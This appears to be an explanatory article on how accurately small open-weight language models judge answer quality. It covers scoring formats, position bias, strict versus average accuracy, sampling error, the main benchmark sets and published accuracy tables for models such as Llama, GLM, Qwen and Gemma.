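# Accuracy of small open-source language models as evaluators of answer quality

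## What a small judge does and how its accuracy is measured

A language model writes text in reply to an instruction. Many instructions, such as a request for advice or a summary, have no single right reply that a program could check against a key, and having people grade thousands of replies is slow and expensive. Developers therefore often use a language model to do the grading. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) made the first systematic study of this practice in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, and called it "LLM-as-a-judge" (LLM stands for large language model). A judge is a language model that assesses answers to an instruction, and a small judge is one with openly released weights and fewer than ten billion parameters.

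Parameters, also called weights, are the numbers inside a model that training adjusts. The *Glossary* from NTIA, the US telecommunications agency, defines weights as numerical parameters that help determine a model's output. A model has open weights when anyone can download those numbers and run the model. People often loosely call such models open source, but the Open Source Initiative, a body that promotes open-source licensing, points out that open weights come without the training code or the training data. The limit of ten billion parameters for a small model is a convention, and *SLMJury* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026) sets its limit at 14 billion. In practice, hardware is what matters. At two bytes per parameter, an eight-billion-parameter model takes up about 16 gigabytes, which fits on one good graphics card.

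### Picking one of two answers, or scoring one

In pairwise comparison the prompt contains an instruction and two answers, and the judge says which answer is better. Singh, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, describe it as the dominant format and write it as a mapping:

(Q, R₁, R₂) → (C, V)

Q is the question, R₁ and R₂ are the two answers, and V is the verdict. C is an optional chain of thought, the reasoning the model writes before the verdict. Some prompts also allow a tie.

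In pointwise scoring, the judge sees one answer and gives it a score. Zheng and colleagues call this single answer grading, and *Prometheus 2* (Kim, Suk and colleagues, 2024) calls it direct assessment. Scales vary widely. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, Tiwari (2026) had two small judges score answers from 0 to 100 against a rubric, a written list of criteria. Laddha and colleagues used a five-point scale for summaries and conversations, but asked only for "correct" or "incorrect" on questions with a known answer.

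The choice between the formats is partly about volume. To compare twenty models' answers to one instruction takes 190 pairwise comparisons, or 380 in both orders, against only twenty scores. On the other hand, Zheng and colleagues warn that single scores may miss subtle differences between two answers, and that absolute scores are likely to shift more than relative verdicts when the judge model changes. The formats can also mix. The default prompt of Lushtaku, Kargi and colleagues (2026), in *JudgeArena*, shows the judge two answers and asks for a score from 0 to 10 for each. Software then turns the two scores into a probability that answer B is the better one:

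P(B better) = 1 / (1 + e^(−0.3 (s_B − s_A)))

Equal scores give 50%, and scores of 6 for A and 8 for B give about 65%.

### Why people want small open judges

Laddha and colleagues give the cost of a commercial judge as N × (αB_in + βB), where N is the number of judgments, B_in and B are the lengths of the prompt and the output in tokens (word fragments), and α and β are the prices per input and output token. Judging each pair in both orders doubles N, and a chain of thought can increase B from a handful of tokens to thousands.

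Using a small model does not always save money. Lushtaku and colleagues report a cost of $0.43 per thousand judgments for the nine-billion-parameter version of Qwen3.5, an open model from Alibaba, and $4.07 for the 27-billion version. Two cheap closed models, GPT-5.4 nano and Gemini 3.1 Flash, cost $0.36 and $0.47, and an open model with 31 billion parameters cost only $0.25. A small model therefore saves money if the alternative is an expensive flagship model or if the user already owns the graphics card, but otherwise it costs about as much as the cheapest commercial models.

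Privacy is a stronger reason to use a small judge. A hospital or bank may not be allowed to send its records to an outside company, but it can run a small judge on its own machines. *From Text to Voice* (2026), a study of how well models call software tools, tested open Qwen3 models as judges for this reason.

A downloaded model also stays the same. *Prometheus* (2023) lists "uncontrolled versioning" among the drawbacks of GPT-4 as a judge. OpenAI can change the model without changing its name, after which new scores can't be compared with old ones. It can also withdraw the model. Lushtaku and colleagues note that several benchmarks relied on GPT-4o, which OpenAI has been retiring.

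The last reason is training. Liu, Shi and colleagues (2024) mention in *REIFE* that a judge's verdicts can serve as a reward, a signal for which outputs another model should produce more often. Such training calls the judge an enormous number of times, so this is where a cheap, fast judge is most useful. It is probably also where the judge's errors do the most harm, because the other model learns whatever the judge wrongly rewards.

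### What counts as the right verdict

Measuring accuracy requires a reference label for each item, which is the verdict the judge should give. Labels come from three sources, and the same accuracy percentage means something different for each.

Some labels record human preference. Visitors to Chatbot Arena, for example, put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the reply they like better, which is partly a matter of taste. *Evaluating Large Language Models at Evaluating Instruction Following* (Zeng, Yu and colleagues, 2023) cites agreement between human annotators of only 66% and 63% on two well-known preference sets, where random choice would give 50%. Because people disagree this often, no judge can get close to 100% accuracy on such labels.

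Other labels rest on objective correctness. Zeng and colleagues built LLMBar, a set of 419 answer pairs in which one answer follows the instruction and the other does not. Their expert annotators agreed on 94% of a sample. Tan, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) built *JudgeBench* from hard questions with checkable solutions, pairing a correct response with an incorrect one. They argue that on difficult material a hurried voter tends to pick the longer or more plausible answer, so a popular vote is a poor guide to which one is right.

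Finally, a larger model can supply the label. Laddha and colleagues took the reference scores for one of their tests from two models, with 120 and 397 billion parameters. This is cheap, but it measures how closely the small judge imitates the large one, so a small judge would lose points for correcting the large one's mistakes. Large judges also sometimes disagree with each other. *From Text to Voice* had human experts review 200 cases on which GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro differed. *JudgeProfile* (2026), which pools judged pairs from many datasets, keeps human, benchmark and AI labels in separate categories, and this seems the right practice.

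### Accuracy over both orders

Position bias is a tendency to prefer an answer because of where it appears in the prompt. Zheng and colleagues tested for it by having GPT-3.5 answer each question twice and showing the two similar answers to a judge in both orders. GPT-4 gave the same verdict both times in 65% of cases. An early version of Claude did so in 24%, and in nearly all the rest it chose whichever answer came first. This is a hard test because two answers from the same model may differ little in quality. *Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026), which used pairs of texts that teachers had compared for ease of understanding, also found position bias mostly on the close pairs.

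The usual remedy is to run every pair twice. Let aᵢ be 1 if the judge picks the better answer of pair i when that answer comes first, and 0 if not. Let bᵢ be the same for the run in which the better answer comes second. Over N pairs there are then two ways to keep score:

average accuracy = (1 / 2N) × Σ (aᵢ + bᵢ)

strict accuracy = (1 / N) × Σ (aᵢ × bᵢ)

When a judge sees each pair of answers in both orders, average accuracy gives half a point for one right verdict, while strict accuracy gives a point only if both verdicts are right. Liu and colleagues and Zeng and colleagues report the average, and "evaluation accuracy" without further comment means the average. Singh and colleagues use the strict score and call it "consistent accuracy". Tan and colleagues also count contradictory verdicts as wrong, but they accept a right verdict in one order with a tie in the other.

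Here is a judge on four pairs:

| Pair | Better answer first | Better answer second | Average score | Strict score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | right | right | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | right | right | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | right | wrong | ½ | 0 |
| 4 | wrong | wrong | 0 | 0 |
| Total | | | 2.5 of 4 = 62.5% | 2 of 4 = 50% |

On pair 3 the judge chose the first answer both times, and the whole gap between the two totals comes from that pair.

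The two scores have different chance levels. A judge that guesses each verdict at random gets 50% on the average score but 25% on the strict score, because it must guess correctly twice. A judge that always picks the first answer gets 50% and 0%. A judge with a consistent but irrelevant preference, such as for longer answers on a test set where length is unrelated to quality, gets about 50% on both.

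If the judge never declares a tie, a simple identity connects the scores. Where d is the share of pairs on which the verdict changes with the order,

average accuracy = strict accuracy + d/2

An average accuracy of 60% is therefore compatible with any strict accuracy from 20% to 60%. Likewise, a strict accuracy of 40% could belong to a judge that is right 60% of the time on average and changes its verdict with the answer order on 40% of pairs, or to a judge that never changes its verdict and is right only 40% of the time, which is worse than chance. Extreme position bias makes the average almost meaningless. Zeng and colleagues found that Falcon-180B, a large open model, gave the same verdict in both orders on only 12% of pairs when it wrote out a chain of thought first. By the identity above, its average accuracy had to be between 44% and 56%, whatever the labels were.

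A judge can also fail to give a readable verdict. Laddha and colleagues count this as an error and report the share of readable outputs separately. That share was close to 100% for most of their judges, but it was 94% for the one-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 when its answers were limited to ten tokens.

### Self-agreement, kappa and rank correlation

Self-agreement is the share of items on which a judge gives the same verdict twice, either when it sees the two answers in swapped order or when it sees the same input again. For swaps, Liu and colleagues report self-agreement as Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance agreement.

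Tiwari shows that a judge can score answers consistently but inaccurately. Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B each scored the same 300 answers three times. Llama gave the same score all three times for 97.3% of the answers, and Qwen did so for 92.3%. Nine people had also scored the answers and agreed closely with one another, but the judges' scores correlated only weakly with the human average (0.275 for Llama and 0.340 for Qwen). All the answers came from GPT-2, a very weak model with 124 million parameters, so the exact correlations may not carry over to better writing.

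Cohen's kappa measures how far two sets of verdicts match beyond what chance would produce:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

p_o is the observed rate of agreement and p_e is the rate expected by chance. With two equally common labels, p_e is 50%, so an accuracy of 60% gives a kappa of 0.2. Kappa is usually low on preference data. On recent Chatbot Arena votes, Lushtaku and colleagues measured a kappa of 0.12 for the nine-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 and 0.17 for the best judge. When they labelled 200 instructions by hand, their own kappa was only 0.2.

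Rank correlation, usually Spearman's, compares two orderings. A value of 1 means the orders are the same, 0 means they are unrelated, and −1 means one is the reverse of the other. Pearson's correlation, the measure behind Tiwari's figures above, compares the scores themselves. Neither detects a constant offset, so a judge that added 20 points to every human score would have a perfect correlation. Tiwari's Llama judge scored 23 points too high on average.

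Researchers also use rank correlation to measure whether a judge puts whole models in the same order as human voters do. This differs from accuracy on single pairs because many individual errors cancel out in a ranking. Over twenty models, Lushtaku and colleagues found a correlation of 0.75 (95% interval 0.41 to 0.93) for the nine-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 and 0.69 (0.29 to 0.92) for the 122-billion version. These estimates are too noisy to show that the smaller model ranks better.

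### Sampling error

Accuracy on a few hundred items is an estimate, and *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives the standard formula for its uncertainty. For accuracy p on n independent items, the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n), and a 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way. LLMBar-Adversarial, the part of LLMBar in which the worse answer looks better on the surface, has 319 pairs, so the interval for a judge with 60% accuracy is about 5 percentage points either way. LLMBar's other part has 100 pairs, and the interval for a judge with 80% accuracy on it is about 8 points either way.

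The n in the formula is the number of pairs. The two verdicts on a pair are not independent, so 319 pairs judged in both orders still count as 319 items. Miller notes that the formula overstates the error when items can earn partial credit, so it gives somewhat too wide an interval for average accuracy. If the judge with 60% accuracy changes its verdict with the order on 30% of the pairs, its interval shrinks from ±5.4 points to about ±4.5.

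*Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) reports simulations with 100 items in which the usual 95% interval contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. It recommends the Wilson interval, which corrects for small samples, or a Bayesian interval. For 80 right out of 100, the Wilson interval runs from 71% to 87%. Estimates of human agreement can be even less certain. The 90% expert agreement that Zeng and colleagues report for the 100-pair part of LLMBar comes from 18 matches in 20 pairs, for which the Wilson interval is roughly 70% to 97%.

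A comparison between two judges, or between one judge before and after a change meant to improve it, includes the sampling error of both results. Suppose accuracy on the 319 adversarial pairs rises from 60% to 65%. If the two results are treated as separate samples, the confidence interval around the 5-point gain is 7.5 points either way. But both runs used the same pairs, so Miller advises analyzing the difference on each pair, which removes the noise from items that are easy or hard for both. If the correlation between the two runs is 0.5, the interval narrows to about 5.3 points either way, and the gain is still not quite statistically significant.

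## The test sets: adversarial pairs, hard instructions and objective correctness

Most published accuracy figures for small judges come from a few test sets. In LLMBar and JudgeBench, one answer in each pair is right and the other is wrong. MT-Bench, InstruSum and HREF record which answer people preferred. Most RewardBench 2 questions have one good answer among four.

### LLMBar: following the instruction against looking good

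Zeng and colleagues built LLMBar's Natural set of 100 pairs by sampling from two existing collections of human preferences, AlpacaFarm and LLMEval², and reading every pair. They discarded pairs with no real difference in quality. In one of these, the instruction was to write a yes-or-no question. One answer asked about lunch and the other about a meeting, but one was still labeled better in the original data. They corrected other pairs. For example, an instruction to "invert" the sentence "The trees were covered with snow" could mean negating it or changing its word order, so they rewrote the instruction to request a syntactic inversion and supplied a correct answer ("Covered with snow were the trees").

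In a typical pair from the finished set, the instruction is to give an imaginative prediction of what happens when a chicken walks into a library. In the better answer, the chicken browses the sections for new books. In the worse one, staff may ask it to leave, which is realistic but not imaginative. Although the Natural set has a natural origin, it was edited so heavily that its examples are less natural, and its labels cleaner, than those a judge would meet in ordinary use.

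In the 319 adversarial pairs, the worse answer may be appealing because of its tone, formatting or detail. The pairs fall into four subsets, based on where the worse answer comes from.

For the Neighbor subset, Zeng and colleagues took an instruction I and searched the same dataset for a similar one, I′:

I′ = the instruction I″ with the highest sim(I, I″), provided that sim(I, I″) < ε

Here sim is an embedding model's measure of how similar two texts are, and the cut-off ε excludes instructions so similar that one answer would suit both. The better answer is a reply to I from a weak seven-billion-parameter model. The worse answer is a reply to I′ from a stronger model or a person, so it is well written but answers a different question.

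GPTInst uses the same method, except that GPT-4 wrote the neighboring instruction and ChatGPT answered it. GPT-4 mostly swapped one phrase for a related one, which makes this subset less varied. For GPTOut, the researchers asked GPT-4 to write an answer that looks correct but doesn't help. It usually produced something either correct or obviously bad, and only 47 pairs remained. The researchers wrote the Manual subset themselves.

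| Subset | Pairs | Instruction | Better answer | Worse answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Neighbor | 134 | Calculate a cube's surface area from a side length of 4 | 96 | An explanation of the general formula, 6s² |
| GPTInst | 92 | Explain the phrase "smaller fish to fry" | Putting smaller tasks first | A good explanation of "bigger fish to fry" |
| GPTOut | 47 | Make up a nickname for me | A request for an interesting fact about the user | The nickname "Nickname" |
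| Manual | 46 | Say what happened in Catalonia on October 1, 2017 | There was an independence referendum | A long paragraph on Catalonia that never mentions the vote |

The researchers checked and corrected all the pairs by hand. In the cube example, the weak model had originally answered 144. A label can still be arguable after this check. In the nickname pair, for example, the answer labeled better contains no nickname.

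Before the manual check, Zeng and colleagues had four judges based on ChatGPT compare each candidate pair in both orders, and dropped the pair if most of the eight verdicts were right. Because of this filter, a judge that favors polished answers can score well below the 50% expected from guessing on the adversarial set. ChatGPT itself scored 32% with a plain prompt. The filter also makes the set hardest for ChatGPT and for models with similar weaknesses. Zeng and colleagues point out that GPTOut may instead favor GPT-4, which may more easily spot bad answers that it wrote itself.

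The unequal subset sizes also affect the average. Zeng and colleagues weight each subset equally, which gives GPT-4 with a plain prompt an average of 73.1%. Weighting every pair equally lowers this to 71.2%, because GPT-4 did worst on the large Neighbor subset. Small differences between adversarial scores from different papers may therefore come from how the scores were averaged.

### Human preferences: MT-Bench, InstruSum and HREF

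MT-Bench has 80 questions, ten in each of eight categories such as writing and math, and each question has a follow-up. One question asks for a travel blog post about Hawaii, and its follow-up asks for a rewrite in which every sentence starts with the letter A. Zheng and colleagues collected about 3,000 expert votes on pairs of answers, mostly from graduate students. A vote can reflect correctness, tone or length, and the label doesn't show which.

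Reported agreement on these votes is 63% when a tie counts as a third possible verdict and 81% when ties are left out. The chance level is about 33% in the first case and 50% in the second. *REIFE*, by Liu and colleagues, used a sample of 200 pairs without ties, so 81% is the relevant figure for it.

InstruSum, from *Benchmarking Generation and Evaluation Capabilities of Large Language Models* (Liu, Fabbri and colleagues, 2023), tests judges on long inputs. It has 100 combinations of a BBC news article, about 1,000 to 1,200 words long, and a specific request written for it, such as a history of a Scottish gold mine in bullet points. Four OpenAI models each wrote a summary, and the researchers added a fifth by lightly editing a model's text. Three crowd workers then ranked the five summaries.

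Only about 5% of the workers who took InstruSum's qualification tests passed, and each task took around half an hour. Krippendorff's alpha, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, was 0.44 for overall quality on pairs. It was only 0.07 for factual consistency, which the researchers attributed partly to how rare the errors were. The workers' overall rankings also tracked missing information more closely than irrelevant information, so the labels probably favor fuller summaries. A bias toward longer answers may raise a judge's accuracy on InstruSum and lower it on LLMBar.

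Each article has five summaries, which make ten pairs per article and 1,000 in all. For *REIFE*, Liu and colleagues kept only the 411 pairs on which the annotators fully agreed. Instructions in this sample average 1,150 words, including the article, compared with 27 in LLMBar-Adversarial and 59 in the MT-Bench sample. A small judge has to find the relevant passages in the article before it can compare the summaries.

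The 411 pairs come from at most 100 articles, and the 200 MT-Bench pairs come from at most 80 questions. Pairs that share an article or a question aren't independent, so confidence intervals based on the usual standard error formula are too narrow.

*HREF* (2024) has 4,258 human-written instructions in 11 categories and, unlike the other preference sets, a human-written response to each one. Giving a judge these responses as reference answers, which are good answers to guide its evaluation, improved agreement with human judges by up to 3.2%. *HREF* keeps part of its data hidden so that developers can't train on it.

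Work on small judges uses a much smaller subset of HREF, drawn from the pairs of answers that people have compared. For *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains*, Shi, Liu and colleagues (2026) selected 355 pairs: 56 on classification, 73 on answering questions from a given text, 64 on extracting information, 70 on generating text and 92 on rewriting. They left out summarization, which InstruSum already covers, as well as brainstorming and open questions, partly because verdicts on those two are more subjective. Their HREF scores therefore cover the tasks on which people are most likely to agree.

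### JudgeBench and the case against human preference

Tan and colleagues built JudgeBench on the view that a judge should apply three criteria in a fixed order. The judge should first check whether an answer follows the instruction, then whether it is factually and logically correct, and should compare style only between answers that pass both tests. For example, when a user asks for the capital of Spain, "Barcelona" is a better reply than "1+1=2" because it is at least an attempt to answer, and a correct reply is better than both.

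They use this order to argue against popular votes on hard questions. People can easily see whether an answer follows a simple instruction and whether they like its style, but crowd workers usually lack the expertise and time to check a proof or code. They then put style above correctness when they vote, and a judge that agreed perfectly with their votes would make the same mistake.

The argument is convincing for questions with an answer key, but it is weaker against human labels in general, because the problem lies with hurried non-experts. Experts with enough time could label hard pairs well, but they would cost much more.

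JudgeBench avoids the price by starting from existing exams with known answers:

1. GPT-4o, a leading model in 2024, answers each question several times.
2. A program compares each answer with the key. For the multiple-choice, reasoning and math questions, a second model also checks it, and Tan and colleagues discard answers on which the two checks differ. In one such case GPT-4o had chosen the right option but typed "IIIIi" where the program expected "IIIII".
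3. Questions that GPT-4o always got right or always got wrong drop out.
4. For each remaining question, one correct and one incorrect answer form a pair.

The resulting set has 350 pairs of answers, with 154 on academic knowledge, 98 on reasoning, 56 on math and 42 on coding. One question is about the capacity of a noisy communication channel. Both answers apply a standard formula and look equally competent, but one gets the correct value, 0.5 bits, and the other gets about 0.79.

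Taking both answers from one model removes most surface clues. Correct answers average 562 tokens and incorrect ones 561, so a judge gains nothing by preferring longer answers. But this method biases the test against the model that wrote the answers. When Tan and colleagues built a second version from the answers of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, that model's score as a judge fell from 64.3% to 44.8%. This bias does not affect small judges, because neither version uses their answers.

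JudgeBench also measures something close to the ability to solve the problems. GPT-4o solved 54.6% of the questions and judged 56.6% of the pairs correctly, and the two figures were also fairly close for three other models. They differ more within subjects, as the models were better at judging math answers than at solving the problems, while on code they were better at solving. A small model that can't do college-level physics will probably score badly on JudgeBench even if it would be a good judge of everyday answers.

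JudgeBench uses strict scoring, so random guessing gives 25%, not the 50% that Tan and colleagues state. A score of 35% on JudgeBench is therefore not comparable with 35% on LLMBar.

Many requests have several correct answers, and the user cares which one is clearer, kinder or funnier. LLMBar and JudgeBench exclude such pairs by design, so a perfect score on both would be weak evidence of how well a judge chooses between two poems or two sound explanations of the same idea. JudgeBench also can't detect a judge that would pick a long wrong answer over a short right one, because the two answers in each pair match in style and length. LLMBar-Adversarial can, which is a good reason to use the two together.

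### RewardBench 2: choosing among four

*RewardBench 2* (2025) tests reward models, which are trained to score answers, but it can also test judges. It has 1,865 cases in six subsets: factuality, focus, math, precise instruction following, safety and ties. Outside the ties subset, each case has one good answer and three rejected ones from several models, so choosing at random gives 25% accuracy. As in LLMBar, the labels are meant to reflect correctness rather than majority taste.

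The benchmark uses human-written prompts that did not appear in earlier test sets. The original RewardBench had neither feature. It reused older sets, including LLMBar and MT-Bench, so good scores on RewardBench and LLMBar are partly the same result. Tan and colleagues report accuracies of up to 97% on RewardBench's math and coding parts, and suspect that reward models had trained on the data.

Scores on RewardBench 2 depend on which cases a researcher uses. *Beyond Rubrics* (2026), for example, drops the ties subset because it doesn't fit a format with a single best answer, which leaves 1,763 cases. It sets aside 100 cases from each of the other five subsets to develop its method and tests on the remaining 1,263.

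### The highest score worth expecting

| Test set | Items | Source of the label | Human agreement | Random guessing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LLMBar-Natural | 100 | Researchers who edited the pairs | 90% | 50% |
| LLMBar-Adversarial | 319 | Researchers who built the pairs | 95% | 50% |
| MT-Bench sample | 200 | Votes by graduate students | 81% | 50% |
| InstruSum sample | 411 | Three crowd workers | 100%, by selection | 50% |
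| HREF sample | 355 | Human annotators | – | 50% |
| JudgeBench | 350 | Answer keys and test programs | – | 25% |
| RewardBench 2 | 1,865 | Correctness | – | 25%, without ties |

It is tempting to read the agreement column as a list of maximum scores. For MT-Bench this is roughly right, though the exact limit depends on why people disagree. Suppose first that every pair has a true winner and that each annotator independently finds it with probability q. Two annotators agree if both are right or both are wrong, so their rate of agreement a is

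a = q² + (1 − q)², which gives q = (1 + √(2a − 1)) / 2

For a = 81%, q is about 89%. A flawless judge would match a single annotator's vote 89% of the time.

If annotators instead never slip, but split evenly on some pairs where the choice is purely a matter of taste, they will agree on half of those pairs by chance. For overall agreement to fall to 81%, 38% of all pairs must be of this kind. No judge can be expected to predict more than half of those labels, so the best possible score is 81%. Both slips and taste probably play a part, so the highest score to hope for on MT-Bench is between 81% and 89%. (The upper figure rises if several votes decide each label, because slips partly cancel out.) The best of the 375 combinations of model and prompting method in *REIFE* reached 84.0%, so the best judges may have little room left to improve on this set.

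LLMBar's agreement rates show how often two experts who had not worked on the pairs agreed with each other on a sample of 80. The reference labels come from the people who built or edited the pairs and knew which answer was supposed to win. A judge can therefore score above the experts' agreement rate, as GPT-4o did on the Natural set with 97.5%. The agreement rates also come from small samples. The 95% for the adversarial pairs is 57 matches out of 60, with a Wilson interval of 86% to 98%. It seems safe to conclude that people find the adversarial pairs about as clear as the natural ones, and that a judge with 60% on them has a lot of room to improve.

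InstruSum's labels show 100% agreement because only unanimous pairs were selected. Three people choosing at random would agree on a quarter of all pairs, so some unanimous labels may be due to chance. The selection also removed the close calls, which makes the remaining pairs easier than the full set. But the best combination in *REIFE* reached only 82.7%, well below the accuracy the labels should allow. Every JudgeBench label is based on an answer key, so the highest achievable accuracy there should be close to 100%. The reasoning model o3-mini had already reached 81% on JudgeBench under the strict scoring.

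### Why the sets rank judges differently

To measure how hard individual pairs are, Liu and colleagues in *REIFE* gave each pair x a correctness rate, the average accuracy of all N judge setups on it:

C(x) = (1/N) × Σ Acc(x; eᵢ)

where eᵢ is one combination of a model and a prompting method. LLMBar-Natural, MT-Bench and InstruSum had similar distributions, with a small share of pairs that almost every setup got wrong. On LLMBar-Adversarial most pairs were of medium difficulty, and very easy and very hard ones were about equally common. Liu and colleagues suggest that different judges fall for different pairs.

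They also ranked the setups on each test set and compared the rankings. LLMBar-Natural and MT-Bench gave the most similar rankings, while the ranking from LLMBar-Adversarial correlated much less with the other three. They conclude that a serious evaluation needs several test sets.

Their average accuracies for 25 open models show that the disagreement comes from the weakest models. Spearman's correlation between the Natural and MT-Bench scores is 0.98 over all 25 models and 0.93 among the ten weakest. Between the Natural and adversarial scores, it is 0.86 over all 25 but −0.54 among the ten weakest, most of which have fewer than ten billion parameters. Ten models are too few for the exact value to mean much, but the change of sign is striking.

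The likely reason is that accuracy on the adversarial pairs first falls and then rises as judges improve. A very weak judge can't tell good answers from bad and scores near 50%. A somewhat better one recognizes and prefers fluent, detailed writing, which is usually sensible but leads to the wrong choice on these pairs. Only a still better judge checks the answer against the instruction. Gemma-2B averaged 47% on the adversarial set, and Llama-2-70B averaged 37%. On the Natural set they got 45% and 74%. Gemma-2B's higher adversarial score doesn't make it the better judge, because its Natural score shows that it was close to guessing.

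## How accurate small models are without training as judges

A prompted judge is a general-purpose model that assesses answers without training for that task. *REIFE* (Liu et al., October 2024) provides the broadest baseline for small prompted judges. It tested 13 closed and 25 open models, ten of them small, on LLMBar-Natural, LLMBar-Adversarial and samples of MT-Bench and InstruSum.

All 38 models used the same base protocol, a single prompt that asks which of two answers is better for the instruction. It tells the judge to consider first how precisely each answer carries out the instruction, and only then helpfulness, accuracy and detail. It also warns against answers that contain more or less than the instruction asks for. The judge must reply with only "Output (a)" or "Output (b)".

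The baseline scores already include some help from the rules in the short prompt. When Zeng and colleagues added similar rules to a prompt that had none, GPT-4's accuracy on the adversarial pairs rose from 73.1% to 80.8%.

| Judge | Average | Natural | MT-Bench | InstruSum | Adversarial |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GLM-4-9B | 72.0% | 86.0% | 73.5% | 73.4% | 55.0% |
| Yi-1.5-9B | 69.9% | 85.0% | 72.5% | 63.1% | 59.1% |
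| Llama-3.1-8B | 67.0% | 78.0% | 72.5% | 66.5% | 50.9% |
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 59.8% | 64.5% | 66.3% | 60.6% | 48.0% |
| Gemma-7B | 53.4% | 52.5% | 64.5% | 57.4% | 39.3% |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 84.5% | 94.0% | 81.5% | 79.6% | 83.1% |

The ten small judges had average accuracies from 49.6% (Gemma-2B) to 72.0% (GLM-4-9B), so the weakest did no better than random guessing. The best beat some commercial models of the time, including GPT-3.5 Turbo, which scored 63.8%.

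How far a small judge falls behind a large one depends heavily on the test. Llama-3.1-8B trails Llama-3.1-405B by 9 points on MT-Bench, 13 on InstruSum, 16 on the Natural set and 32 on the adversarial set. The adversarial set alone accounts for almost half of the gap between their averages. An accuracy of 72.5% on MT-Bench is respectable, because even a very good judge is unlikely to score much above 81% to 89%. On the adversarial pairs, Llama-3.1-8B's 50.9% is indistinguishable from guessing and GLM-4-9B's 55.0% is borderline. Yi-1.5-9B is the only small judge that clearly exceeds 50% on these pairs.

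The models' ranking doesn't depend much on the prompt. Liu and colleagues also ran the 25 open models with 14 other protocols, and the models' average accuracy across all 15 had a rank correlation of 0.98 with their accuracy under the base protocol. GLM-4-9B averaged 68.1% across all 15, and Llama-3.1-8B averaged 65.7%.

Individual scores are less stable. *REIFE* reports an average of 59.8% for Mistral-7B-v0.3 over four test sets, while Shi and colleagues report a base-protocol average of 47.0% over the same four test sets plus HREF. Adding HREF cannot explain the gap, because the model's score on it would have to be below zero. The difference must come from how the two studies ran the model or read its replies, and a weak judge may be especially sensitive to such details.

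### Why a larger judge can score worse on adversarial pairs

In the Llama 2 series, accuracy on the adversarial pairs fell as the models grew. In the later Llama series it rose steeply:

| Judge | Natural | Adversarial | Average over four sets |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-2-7B | 42.5% | 49.5% | 50.1% |
| Llama-2-13B | 65.0% | 36.4% | 57.2% |
| Llama-2-70B | 80.0% | 32.4% | 62.9% |
| Llama-3-8B | 70.5% | 43.6% | 62.1% |
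| Llama-3-70B | 87.0% | 72.7% | 79.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 78.0% | 50.9% | 67.0% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 90.5% | 79.3% | 82.9% |

The scores allow a partial test of the idea that the weakest judges guess while middling ones fall for polished answers. Let R be the share of pairs on which a judge is right in both orders, and W the share on which it is wrong in both orders. On all other pairs the verdict changes with the order and earns half a point, so

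R − W = 2 × average accuracy − 1

For Llama-2-70B on the adversarial pairs, R − W is −35%. The model therefore chose the worse answer in both orders on at least 35% of the pairs, and did so at least 35 percentage points more often than it chose the better answer in both. Guessing would make R and W equal on average, and position bias would change the verdict when the answers swap places. Neither explains the result, so something in the worse answers must have led the model to choose them.

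An adversarial score near 50% is harder to interpret, since R and W can both be small or both be large. Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B score almost the same on the adversarial set but differ greatly as judges. Llama-2-7B also scores 42.5% on the Natural set and 52.0% on MT-Bench, so it shows hardly any ability to tell good answers from bad. Llama-3.1-8B scores 78.0% on the Natural set, so it can usually find the better answer when neither answer is designed to mislead it. On the adversarial pairs, its successes and consistent errors cancel out.

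In Tülu 2, a series that the Allen Institute for AI built on Llama 2 with its own instruction training, accuracy on the adversarial set falls from 46.9% at seven billion parameters to 38.6% at 13 billion, then rises to 58.0% at 70 billion. Accuracy on the Natural set rises throughout, from 45.5% to 65.5% to 86.5%. The largest Tülu 2 model started from the same pretrained model as Llama-2-70B but scored about 26 points higher than Llama-2-70B's 32.4% on the adversarial set. Size alone therefore does not explain Llama-2-70B's low score, and the later training probably made the difference.

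Across all 25 open models, the dip in adversarial accuracy is much shallower than in the Llama 2 series. The five models below 60% on the Natural set average 44.8% on the adversarial set. The six between 60% and 80% average 42.7%, the ten from 80% to 90% average 55.9%, and the four above 90% average 74.9%. The rise among the strongest models is large, but the initial fall varies by model family. Gemma-7B, for instance, scores only 52.5% on the Natural set and is already well below chance on the adversarial set.

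It is less certain that polish causes the middling judges' errors. Zeng and colleagues' filter kept pairs that ChatGPT got wrong for any reason, so a model that shares ChatGPT's other weaknesses would also fall below 50%. In *REIFE*, GPT-3.5 Turbo, a later version of ChatGPT's model, scored 82.5% on the Natural set and 36.4% on the adversarial one, almost the same as Llama-2-70B.

The most direct evidence that polish sways judges is a small case study of Llama-3-70B's errors by Liu and colleagues. They found that the model, which scored 72.7% on the adversarial pairs, tended to favor positive-sounding answers and ones with numbered lists or a professional layout, even when these did the task worse. It also overlooked context that the instruction did not emphasize, and it miscounted, for example when a password had to have eight letters.

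### Newer judges on a larger collection

The models in *REIFE* are now more than two years old. *JudgeProfile*, from September 2026, compares 21 newer judges, which range from 0.8 billion to 2.8 trillion parameters. Its accuracy figures are based on 11,765 pairs from 17 public sources, with ties left out.

| Judge | Parameters | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 0.8 billion | 47.9% |
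| Qwen3.5-2B | 2 billion | 59.3% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 4 billion | 63.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-7B | 7 billion | 58.7% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 9 billion | 66.7% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 27 billion | 70.8% |
| Llama-4-Scout | 109 billion | 66.9% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 397 billion | 69.1% |
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 72.7% |

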